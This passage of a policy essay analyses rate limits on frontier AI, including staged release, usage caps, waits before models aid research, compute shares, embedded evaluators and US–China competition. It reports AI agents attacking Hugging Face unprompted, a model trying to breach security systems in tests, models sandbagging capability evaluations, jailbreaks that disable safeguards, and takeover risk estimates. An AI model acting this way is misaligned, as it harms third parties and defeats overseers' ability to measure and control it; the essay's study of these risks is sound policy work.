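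A rate limit would also have to set how many users a new model may start with. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached paying ChatGPT users, OpenAI's coding tool and the API on a single day in November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Developers would put off useful safety fixes if every new version had to start again with a small group, but they would describe new models as updates if a new version could start with as many users as the last one had reached.

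Another weakness is that one customer can serve thousands of users. The software company Cognition told OpenAI that it was building Astra into its coding agent, Devin, on launch day. A limit on the number of organisations would have counted Cognition once, however many people use Devin. A developer could also choose undemanding first customers, who would be unlikely to find many problems.

Staging also gives defenders a head start, even if nobody learns anything new about the model. Tom's Hardware reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and that Anthropic gave selected partners early access. Those partners could look for flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers had a comparable tool. The June order follows the same idea. It has the government help choose the trusted partners and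 sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

### What a trouble-free stage proves

The usual model for staged access is the drug trial. The US Food and Drug Administration expects a new drug to go through three phases of human testing before approval, and often a fourth afterwards. The last column of the table gives the highest plausible rate of a side effect if no participant suffers it.

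| Phase | Usual number of people | What it is meant to find | Highest rate still plausible after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | A safe dose, common immediate side effects | 14% to 3% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Signs that the drug works, short-term side effects | 1% (with 300 people) |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Benefit compared with a placebo or existing drug, less common side effects | 1% to 0.1% |
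| 4, after approval | Several thousand or more | Rare and long-term side effects | 0.03% (with 10,000 people) |

The last column comes from the "rule of three". If a harm affects each user independently with probability *p*, the chance that it affects none of *n* users is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm when none of the *n* users is affected.

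If a thousand users have no trouble, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users would go unnoticed in 37% of stages of that size. If the developer then opened the model to 100 million people, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 300,000 cases. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million trouble-free users, which is too many for a small trial.

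A small stage is good at finding common faults. It can also show how often safeguards block legitimate work, which OpenAI expected to happen more often than it would like when Astra launched. For the harms that worry regulators most, the drug comparison overstates what a small stage can detect, because the rule of three assumes that the people in the trial resemble those who come later and that each person is an independent test.

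The first assumption does not hold for deliberate harm. A drug's side effects can appear before the drug is approved, but a criminal can wait for a model's general release before misusing it. The first users of a staged release are also the least likely to misuse the model, because the developer picked them for being trustworthy. If companies that defend power stations used a model for a year without incident, the developer would still know almost nothing about what a ransomware gang would do with it.

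The second assumption fails because every user has the same model. Suppose someone finds a phrase that switches off the model's safeguards and posts it online. The phrase works on every account that day, so incidents can go from zero to thousands. A month without incidents among a thousand users is therefore closer to one observation than to a thousand. With one observation, the exact formula excludes only probabilities above 95%. The problem is worse with agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) if copies of one model fail in the same way or work together.

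Phase 3 drug trials also last longer, commonly one to four years, so slow side effects have time to appear, and they have a control group. Without one, if fraud rises slightly after a new model is released, nobody can tell whether the model is responsible, since some fraud would have happened anyway. A regulator could partly solve this by having the developer give the new model to a random half of the first users and leave the other half with the old one. That would work for detecting harms to the users themselves, but much less well for harms to other people.

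Testers can find rare, deliberate harms more effectively by trying to provoke them than by waiting for them to occur. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July, OpenAI set very hard tasks in a simulated environment and gave models a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A few hundred such tests can reveal more about this danger than a million ordinary conversations, because each puts the model in a situation that might otherwise almost never arise. The rule of three still applies, so 300 tests without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 in that situation, and the rate might be higher in others.

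### Ceilings on total use

A regulator could cap the number of users, the number of agents running at once, or the actions agents take per hour, rather than choosing who gets access. A cap on users suits harms that grow with the size of the audience, such as dependence on a chatbot. The number of users is a poor measure for agents, because one customer can run thousands of copies.

The damage that agents can do depends on how many there are, how fast they act and how long the operator takes to notice and stop them. If 10,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour and the operator needs half an hour to stop them, they can take 300,000 actions first. Cutting the response time to 15 minutes halves that number, just as removing half the agents would. A sensible rule would therefore let a developer run more agents if it can show, in surprise drills, that it detects and stops bad behaviour quickly.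 The regulator would base any increase in the limit on the drill results and the rate of incidents per million actions.

A ceiling on hosted agents is the easiest of the four designs to adjust because it can go up or down every week, whereas a waiting period is over once the model is out. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that theirs never comes down. Developers of hosted models also have much of the equipment for it. OpenAI says that it monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, that this takes significant computing power, and that the monitoring system can stop a suspicious task automatically.

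The weak point of a ceiling is the unit it counts. A developer could call a hundred cooperating agents one agent, and an agent could write a program that performs a thousand operations and run it as a single action. Counting computation avoids both problems, but newer models get more done with less of it. OpenAI found that Astra wrote working attacks on recently disclosed browser flaws far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing much less text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from less output as a way for customers to do more within their usage limits. A fixed ceiling would therefore allow more with each generation unless the regulator kept lowering it. A ceiling for each company also doesn't limit total use, because customers who reach one developer's limit can go to another.

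### Limits on each account

Developers already limit how much each account can use, mainly to ration computing capacity and sell more expensive plans. The same limits can slow misuse by counting a customer's requests, refused requests or hours of agent work. A law could set a low limit for anonymous accounts and let the developer raise it for customers who prove their identity, explain why they need more or have a long clean record. In a related practice, OpenAI's Astra already refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers risky.

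Limits on attempts work well together with refusals. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were an independent draw at those rates, someone with five attempts would get at least one answer 93% of the time from Sol but only 36% of the time from Astra. With 30 attempts, the figure for Astra would also be 93%. Suspending an account after five refused requests would therefore prevent a good deal of misuse, as long as the attacker could not open six accounts. (Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from each refusal, and OpenAI has other safeguards that these figures leave out.)

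Slowing an account down also gives the developer more time to notice an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours to complete AISI's simulated attack, in a network without human defenders and with the model's safeguards off. At a tenth of the speed, it would take about fifty hours. An attack that would otherwise finish overnight could then be caught partway through, but only if someone were watching.

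The obvious way around the limit is to use more accounts, whether new, stolen or rented from a reseller. Identity checks make accounts more expensive but don't stop someone who buys them from real people. An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces and send them to different companies, so that none of them sees the whole. OpenAI now monitors risky users across separate conversations, but it can't see what they ask a competitor's model. A law could require developers to share warnings about suspended customers, though this would give customers less privacy. Developers can't enforce any such limit on a model whose weights are public.

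## Limits on how fast frontier capability may grow

Limits on release do not restrict how fast a developer can build more capable models that it keeps in-house. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on American and Australian government websites happened during research and testing, and came from models that customers could not yet use. They want safety rules for development itself. Several other proposals go further and would limit how fast a developer may improve its models.

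People in the industry call this "pacing the frontier", after an open letter from the summer of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. They mainly want to limit future acceleration.

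*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's head (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. That year or two is a reasonable standard for judging how long a rule should delay those capabilities.

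### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that includes a compulsory wait. According to Mynavi News (2026), a developer that finishes training a much more capable frontier model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. To enforce the wait, the agency would need to know when training ended and what the developer did with the model afterwards.

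Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait starts when training ends and covers models that advance the state of the art. It exempts security and safety research if Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is meant to keep a self-sustaining process from accelerating out of control and to give people time to study a model before it is used in research. Before Amodei's essay, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had suggested that companies write "AI development speed limits" into their own safety policies.

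The trigger for this wait is as hard to draft as the trigger for a wait before release. If only a large jump in capability starts the wait, a developer could train a series of models that each improve slightly on the last and never have to wait. It could also use a model before its training officially ends, since a partly trained version may already be better than the company's other models. One solution would be to compare each new version, finished or not, with the best model the developer is already allowed to use for research. Small improvements would then add up until they triggered the wait.

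The effect of a 60- to 90-day wait also depends on how often new models appear. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research this autumn and identified three unreleased models. The models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a 14-day wait would usually end before the next model was ready. Under a 90-day wait, the July model would have been the newest one Anthropic's researchers could have used for nearly all of October.

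Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. This is a one-off decision, not a rule, but it is some evidence of how a developer uses extra time. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic move people into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News reports that the company now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Smaller research projects continued throughout the delay. The number of issues doesn't measure how serious they were, but some of these changes probably reduce the harm a model could do.

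### What a wait does to the growth rate

A simple model gives a sense of how much a wait slows things down. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that progress is proportional to the capability of the newest model the developer may use. If *C*(*t*) is capability at time *t* and *W* is the wait, that model dates from *t* − *W*:

d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*(*t* − *W*)

If capability grows exponentially at rate *g*, the permitted model is less capable than the newest one by a factor of exp(−*gW*), so:

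*g* = *k* × exp(−*gW*)

The growth rate *g* appears on both sides of the equation because slower growth also narrows the gap between the permitted model and the newest one. The doubling time is ln 2/*g*. METR's time horizon doubles roughly every four months, which gives a *k* of about 0.173 per month if there is no wait.

| Wait | Doubling time if AI does all the research | Doubling time if AI accounts for 40% of progress |
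|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 9 months | 8.4 months | 5.5 months |

The middle column overstates the effect, because humans still do much of the work. METR's autumn study contains the best outside evidence of how much. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the long extracts that Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reprints. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts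 for 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress. The last column applies the wait only to that part:

*g* = 0.6*k* + 0.4*k* × exp(−*gW*)

The 40% is a rough estimate. It would be 18% if the true speed-up were 1.3 times and 53% if it were 3 times, and it ignores the help that AI was already giving in 2024 and 2025. Other estimates of AI's contribution are no more certain. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae reports that METR gives these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers produce that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, assuming that each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues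 disagree.

Amodei's fear about the next 6 to 12 months gives a timescale for judging the table. At a four-month doubling time, twelve months is three doublings. With a three-month wait, three doublings take between 14 and 17 months, a delay of two to five months. A 14-day wait adds a month at most. A nine-month wait adds about four and a half months if AI accounts for 40% of progress, and 13 months if AI accounts for all of it. A wait of the length Amodei proposes would therefore add much less than a year or two by itself.

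A wait becomes more effective as growth speeds up. If AI did all the research, a three-month wait would lengthen a doubling time of one month to 2.4 months, but a doubling time of one year to only about 14 months. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development should therefore expect the rule to slow progress very little, while those who expect an explosive acceleration have more to gain from it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mostly assists human researchers, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

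### Older models and shares of compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a list of possible rules in August 2026. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers with existing models. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

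A rule with a longer wait would let companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training. The wait would be at least three times as long as Amodei's and would depend only on the model's age, so nobody would have to judge whether the model is much more capable than the last one. The rule would also delay when a model able to sabotage research, or to give its successor its own goals, could take part in that research. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, the reverse of what they do now, and the AI Futures Project thinks this would help society respond.

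To enforce the age limit, auditors would have to decide whether what a newer model is doing counts as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. Auditors would also have to watch for new training of old models. Otherwise, a company could evade the limit by improving last year's model and keeping its original date, so the nine months would have to restart after each round of training.

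The AI Futures Project's main alternative is to divide a company's compute by use. At least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the split. A company could evade the limit by having a friendly customer generate training data with the 70% and sell it back, or by training on customers' conversations, so the group would forbid both.

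Limiting the share of compute a company spends on making models more capable does not fix the amount, because its total compute can grow. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on this work, the rule cuts that to 10%, and the company doubles its total compute every year. After two years and four months, it would have as much compute for this work as it had before the rule. (The 10% is the AI Futures Project's estimate of the effective share. It assumes that the published safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would.) The group therefore wants the government to measure capability directly and adjust the shares.

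Timing is another drawback. The group expects constant shares to slow progress most while models are still relatively weak, but a slowdown is worth more later, when the dangers are greater and the models can do more of the safety work. The nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the shares at first and slow it more once models are more capable.

### Limits tied to risk

Speed is only a rough proxy for danger. A developer that has just caught its model sabotaging a test has more reason to stop than one that hasn't, however fast either is moving. The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government cap risk instead of speed. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work in a coming period causes a catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. As an example, the group suggests a cap of about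 1% existential risk per company per month.

The group bases this number on pessimistic guesses. It assumes that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that good regulation could reduce that chance to about 40%. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months have a combined chance of about 42%, which is close to that figure. But a monthly limit doesn't account for how long the danger lasts. If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months, the three companies could obey the rule and still reach a combined chance of about 60%. A limit on the total risk would avoid this problem.

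The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe per company is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. There is also no good way to check assessors' estimates of the risk. By the rule of three, ruling out a monthly risk above 1% would take 300 company-months without a catastrophe, which is more than eight years for three companies. Until then, assessors with estimates as different as 0.5% and 2% could cite the same clean record.

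Amodei's last principle also ties progress to safety, but without putting a number on the risk. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities could stop the model's training or use. Standards such as those for protecting model weights are easier for a regulator to check than a probability, but the regulator would still have to choose the tests that show which level a model has reached.

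Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that requiring safety cases would slow companies down today. A safety case is an argument a developer makes to auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement under great pressure to let development continue, and companies could end up doing the same dangerous things with official approval. He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Thieves could also steal research findings from a company that never deploys a dangerous model.

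Westover's objections are a good reason not to rely on safety standards alone. A fixed wait at least slows a developer down even if no one rejects its safety argument. Amodei proposes both safety standards and a fixed wait.

### Compute caps and hardware metering

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, at least until people can control it. In *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. He would also cap how fast a model runs, at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Both caps set a maximum level rather than a growth rate, but they would work as rate limits if the government raised them gradually.

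Aguirre's caps have the clearest enforcement plan of these proposals, because compute is easy to count and a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. Developers would first report quarterly estimates of the compute they use, and would eventually attach cryptographic proof of that compute to each output. Much of the enforcement could be built into the chips. Under hardware metering, a chip would be licensed for a certain amount of training or use. Once that ran out, the model would stop unless the authority gave new permission. Chips could also be designed to connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of the cluster a company can build. Aguirre says that phones and laptops already contain similar security features and that the authority would not need to see the model or its data.

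He concedes that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters under the caps, and that better algorithms could require lower caps or make compute largely irrelevant. METR's study suggests that better algorithms are already a serious problem for the caps. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up. A cap on training compute could still have slowed the company, but it would not have addressed the cause of the speed-up. The cap on running speed comes closer to addressing it, since AI that does research uses a lot of compute while it runs. However, a company could get around that cap by running many separate systems that each stay below the limit.

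### Measuring capability and sorting research

Any rule that depends on capability gives developers a reason to make their models look weak. The AI Futures Project expects that some would train models to underperform on tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on such tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Secret benchmarks would help too. However, GPT-6 Astra can underperform unnoticed when researchers push it to, which is a reason to be less optimistic.

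Even if developers report scores honestly, people can disagree about how fast capability is growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, so whether a limit on the growth rate applied could depend on which measure the law named. Anthropic's own index shows growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but even with a year of data the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included unreleased models. A regulator that tested only public models would therefore detect an acceleration late.

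A limit on the growth rate is closer to what people care about, but a simple count of days has the advantage that a regulator can tell immediately whether the required time has passed.

Measuring the limit in days does not solve the problem with the exemption for safety research, though. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own work than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of the two. Anthropic, for example, is revising its training data and its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) to improve alignment. Cleaner data and better-designed tasks may well make the next model more capable too. A new model that helps with this work during its 14-day wait is both doing safety research and improving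 its successor.

To discourage companies from using their safety compute for capability research, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish what they do with it. A company that misused the compute this way would pay for the research and share the benefit with its competitors. One drawback is that safety researchers may avoid working on the company's newest systems so they don't reveal how those systems are built, and safety research on older systems is less useful. The group would therefore let companies withhold some material, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and would start with a safety share of about 5% of compute, small enough that misusing all of it would do little harm.

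### What embedded evaluators can check

Most of these rules need someone inside the company who can see what it is doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators are outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access, similar to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Race Could Spin Out Of Control*, Anthropic offered them desks, badges and powers like those of its own risk staff, and the right to publish their findings without company edits. Anthropic can still redact material that is private, commercially sensitive or a security risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

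Evaluators could enforce a wait by comparing the date training ended with the records of which model did which job. They could enforce compute shares by checking what was running on the company's chips. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if the penalties were harsh. Evaluators are less likely to catch violations that leave no record, such as a researcher asking the new model for ideas during permitted safety work and later using them to design its successor.

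METR's experience gives some idea of how much outsiders get to see. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. In the autumn study, Anthropic provided much more detailed data on its research and about 15 staff interviews, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A regulator enforcing a speed limit would need to see those details, even if there are reasons to keep them from the public and competitors.

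McCandlish also said that the study was separate from the embedded evaluator programme. Zvi writes that the programme has not fully lived up to its promise either, because even companies with nothing else to hide have intellectual property to protect. METR's independence is also a question. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies give it access to their models and free usage.

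The alternative is to trust each company's account of itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February risk report, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Few institutions are ready to make a better assessment, and most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies still have to be developed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI was far more specific about preemption than about these.

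### Critics who want a ban

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, called Amodei's proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports him on the waits. Amodei could reply that the agency may extend the wait and that his capability thresholds could stop a dangerous model altogether, but then the result depends on how willing officials are to use those powers.

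A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders argues for stopping rather than slowing down, comparing AI development to racing towards a cliff.

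Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. Zvi thinks he should say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it, since that would remove his concern about authoritarian states. The disagreement would then be about whether anyone knows how to build such systems safely, which is probably what it should be about.

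A ban also faces practical difficulties. Any strong AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the 60 votes are probably attainable but that an override would be hard at today's level of concern. A ban on superintelligence also still has the measurement problem, because somebody would have to decide which models surpass human abilities, preferably before a company finishes training one. The bill's temporary pause would be easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily check whether a company is training a large model than predict what the model will be able to do.

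### Critics who distrust the regulator

Other critics worry more about who would hold the power. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside auditors supervising Anthropic's competitors would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

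Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe offers a milder version. He believes many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the leading American companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Hot Air accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation that it can control, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI suspects that it wants as little oversight as possible. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but according to Common Dreams he notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have preempted some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

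Both suspicions are reasons to care about how much discretion a 90-day wait gives officials and auditors, though neither makes it a bad rule. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Compute shares are harder to abuse because they are the same for every company, and bribery is easier to detect when a rule is clear. A fixed wait has the same advantages. The agency's power to extend the wait is more open to abuse, so a statute could set a maximum extension and require the agency to give its reasons. The statute could also stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, which would partly answer the complaint about Anthropic's friends.

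## What rate limits cost

The limits described so far would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, which is the objection opponents of a slowdown raise most often. A limit can also let companies build up computing capacity and use it all at once later, and it can protect the companies that already lead.

### Foreign rivals

President Trump opposes slowing down because he wants to keep the American lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains an irreversible advantage, a few months' lead could matter more than the safety work a slowdown would allow. Amodei accepts part of this argument. Qian's *Why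 the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

The argument depends on Chinese developers keeping their present speed whatever American companies do. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found this doubtful because much of China's progress comes from following American work.

One way to follow is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. American companies have no better model to copy, so their models have to search for solutions through reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that reinforcement learning now takes more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that distils skips much of this search because its model learns to imitate answers from one that has already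 done it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

If American companies take longer to build their next model, Chinese developers must either wait to distil it or do the expensive exploratory work themselves. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers also copy efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data months later at a lower price. They learn partly from published research and partly through theft.

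American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk accordingly puts China about 6–7 months behind now, and 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The 6–7 month figure compares public release dates. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer.

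Other estimates are similar. Hindustan Times puts the gap at three to six months, which the researcher Saif Khan thinks could almost double without distillation. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. That is plausible on ChinaTalk's figures, which imply that Chinese developers would reach a stationary American frontier in 6–7 months if they could continue at today's pace by themselves, or 13–14 months if they first had to replace everything they now gain by following. These estimates are less independent than they look, since several seem to use the same benchmark index or the same compute comparison.

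### Limits on inputs and delays to release

ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on inputs or methods, such as compute or the use of AI in research, from delays before release. It predicts that input limits would take away a good part of the United States' lead, but not all of it. Each further step in capability multiplies the compute required, so halving compute reduces capability by much less than half.

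As a rough check, the 16-fold compute advantage in IFP's figures is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months of lead. The table applies that rate to cuts in the compute American companies use to make models more capable, and assumes that the trailing side still recovers half of any lead by following.

| Share of that compute American companies keep | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead after following |
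|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A fifth | 3.2 times | 5.5 months | 2.7 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The third row corresponds to the AI Futures Project's compute shares, if a company now spends half its compute on capability and the rule cuts that to an effective 10%. The lead would shrink by more than half but not disappear. The table shows the lead's eventual size if China's compute did not catch up. If Chinese companies bought or rented many more chips during the limit, the same cut could eliminate the lead.

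Amodei's proposed wait would slow progress less. A three-month wait before a new model is allowed to help with AI research would add two to five months to the next three doublings of capability. That delay would use up between a third and three quarters of a 6.5-month lead over Chinese developers if they didn't slow down at all, and less if they did.

ChinaTalk concludes that delaying the release of American models would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese models and might widen it. Suppose China gains six months by following American companies, and those companies hold each model back for six months longer. Chinese developers then lose about six months of fresh material to copy, while the delay does not make the American models in the laboratory any worse. American companies would lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

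This result might not hold if resellers obtain a model through a trusted partner with early access, or if spies steal the weights before release. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so racing ahead could give China the same capabilities almost immediately. If companies used a slower period to improve security, the American lead might end up larger than if they had raced.

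### How far China would slow down too

The best reply to ChinaTalk is that its estimates describe a time when copying was easy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but China's speed will depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would start from a longer lead and use it up faster.

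The protection these safeguards provide may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, considers the current technical defences insufficient. A grey market in China resells access to Claude. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers can see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese developer can check whether the code works without seeing any hidden reasoning. Coding is also the capability that matters most for AI research and cyberattacks.

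Chinese developers may also choose to stop copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap with the leader but will make it hard to overtake them. A long American slowdown would give other Chinese companies more reason to invest in original work. Those companies would not lack talent, since Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin.

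Measures of the gap also differ. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A small difference in scores can still take months to close when both models score near the maximum on a test. But if the lead is only three months, even Amodei's wait could use it all up.

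On these numbers, the United States can probably risk waiting weeks or a few months by itself, but a halt of more than a year would need an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project says the government could lift a domestic limit if China were about to take the lead. Someone would have to decide beforehand how small a lead is too small. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The policies she examined seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better, in which case no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down.

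### Compute overhang

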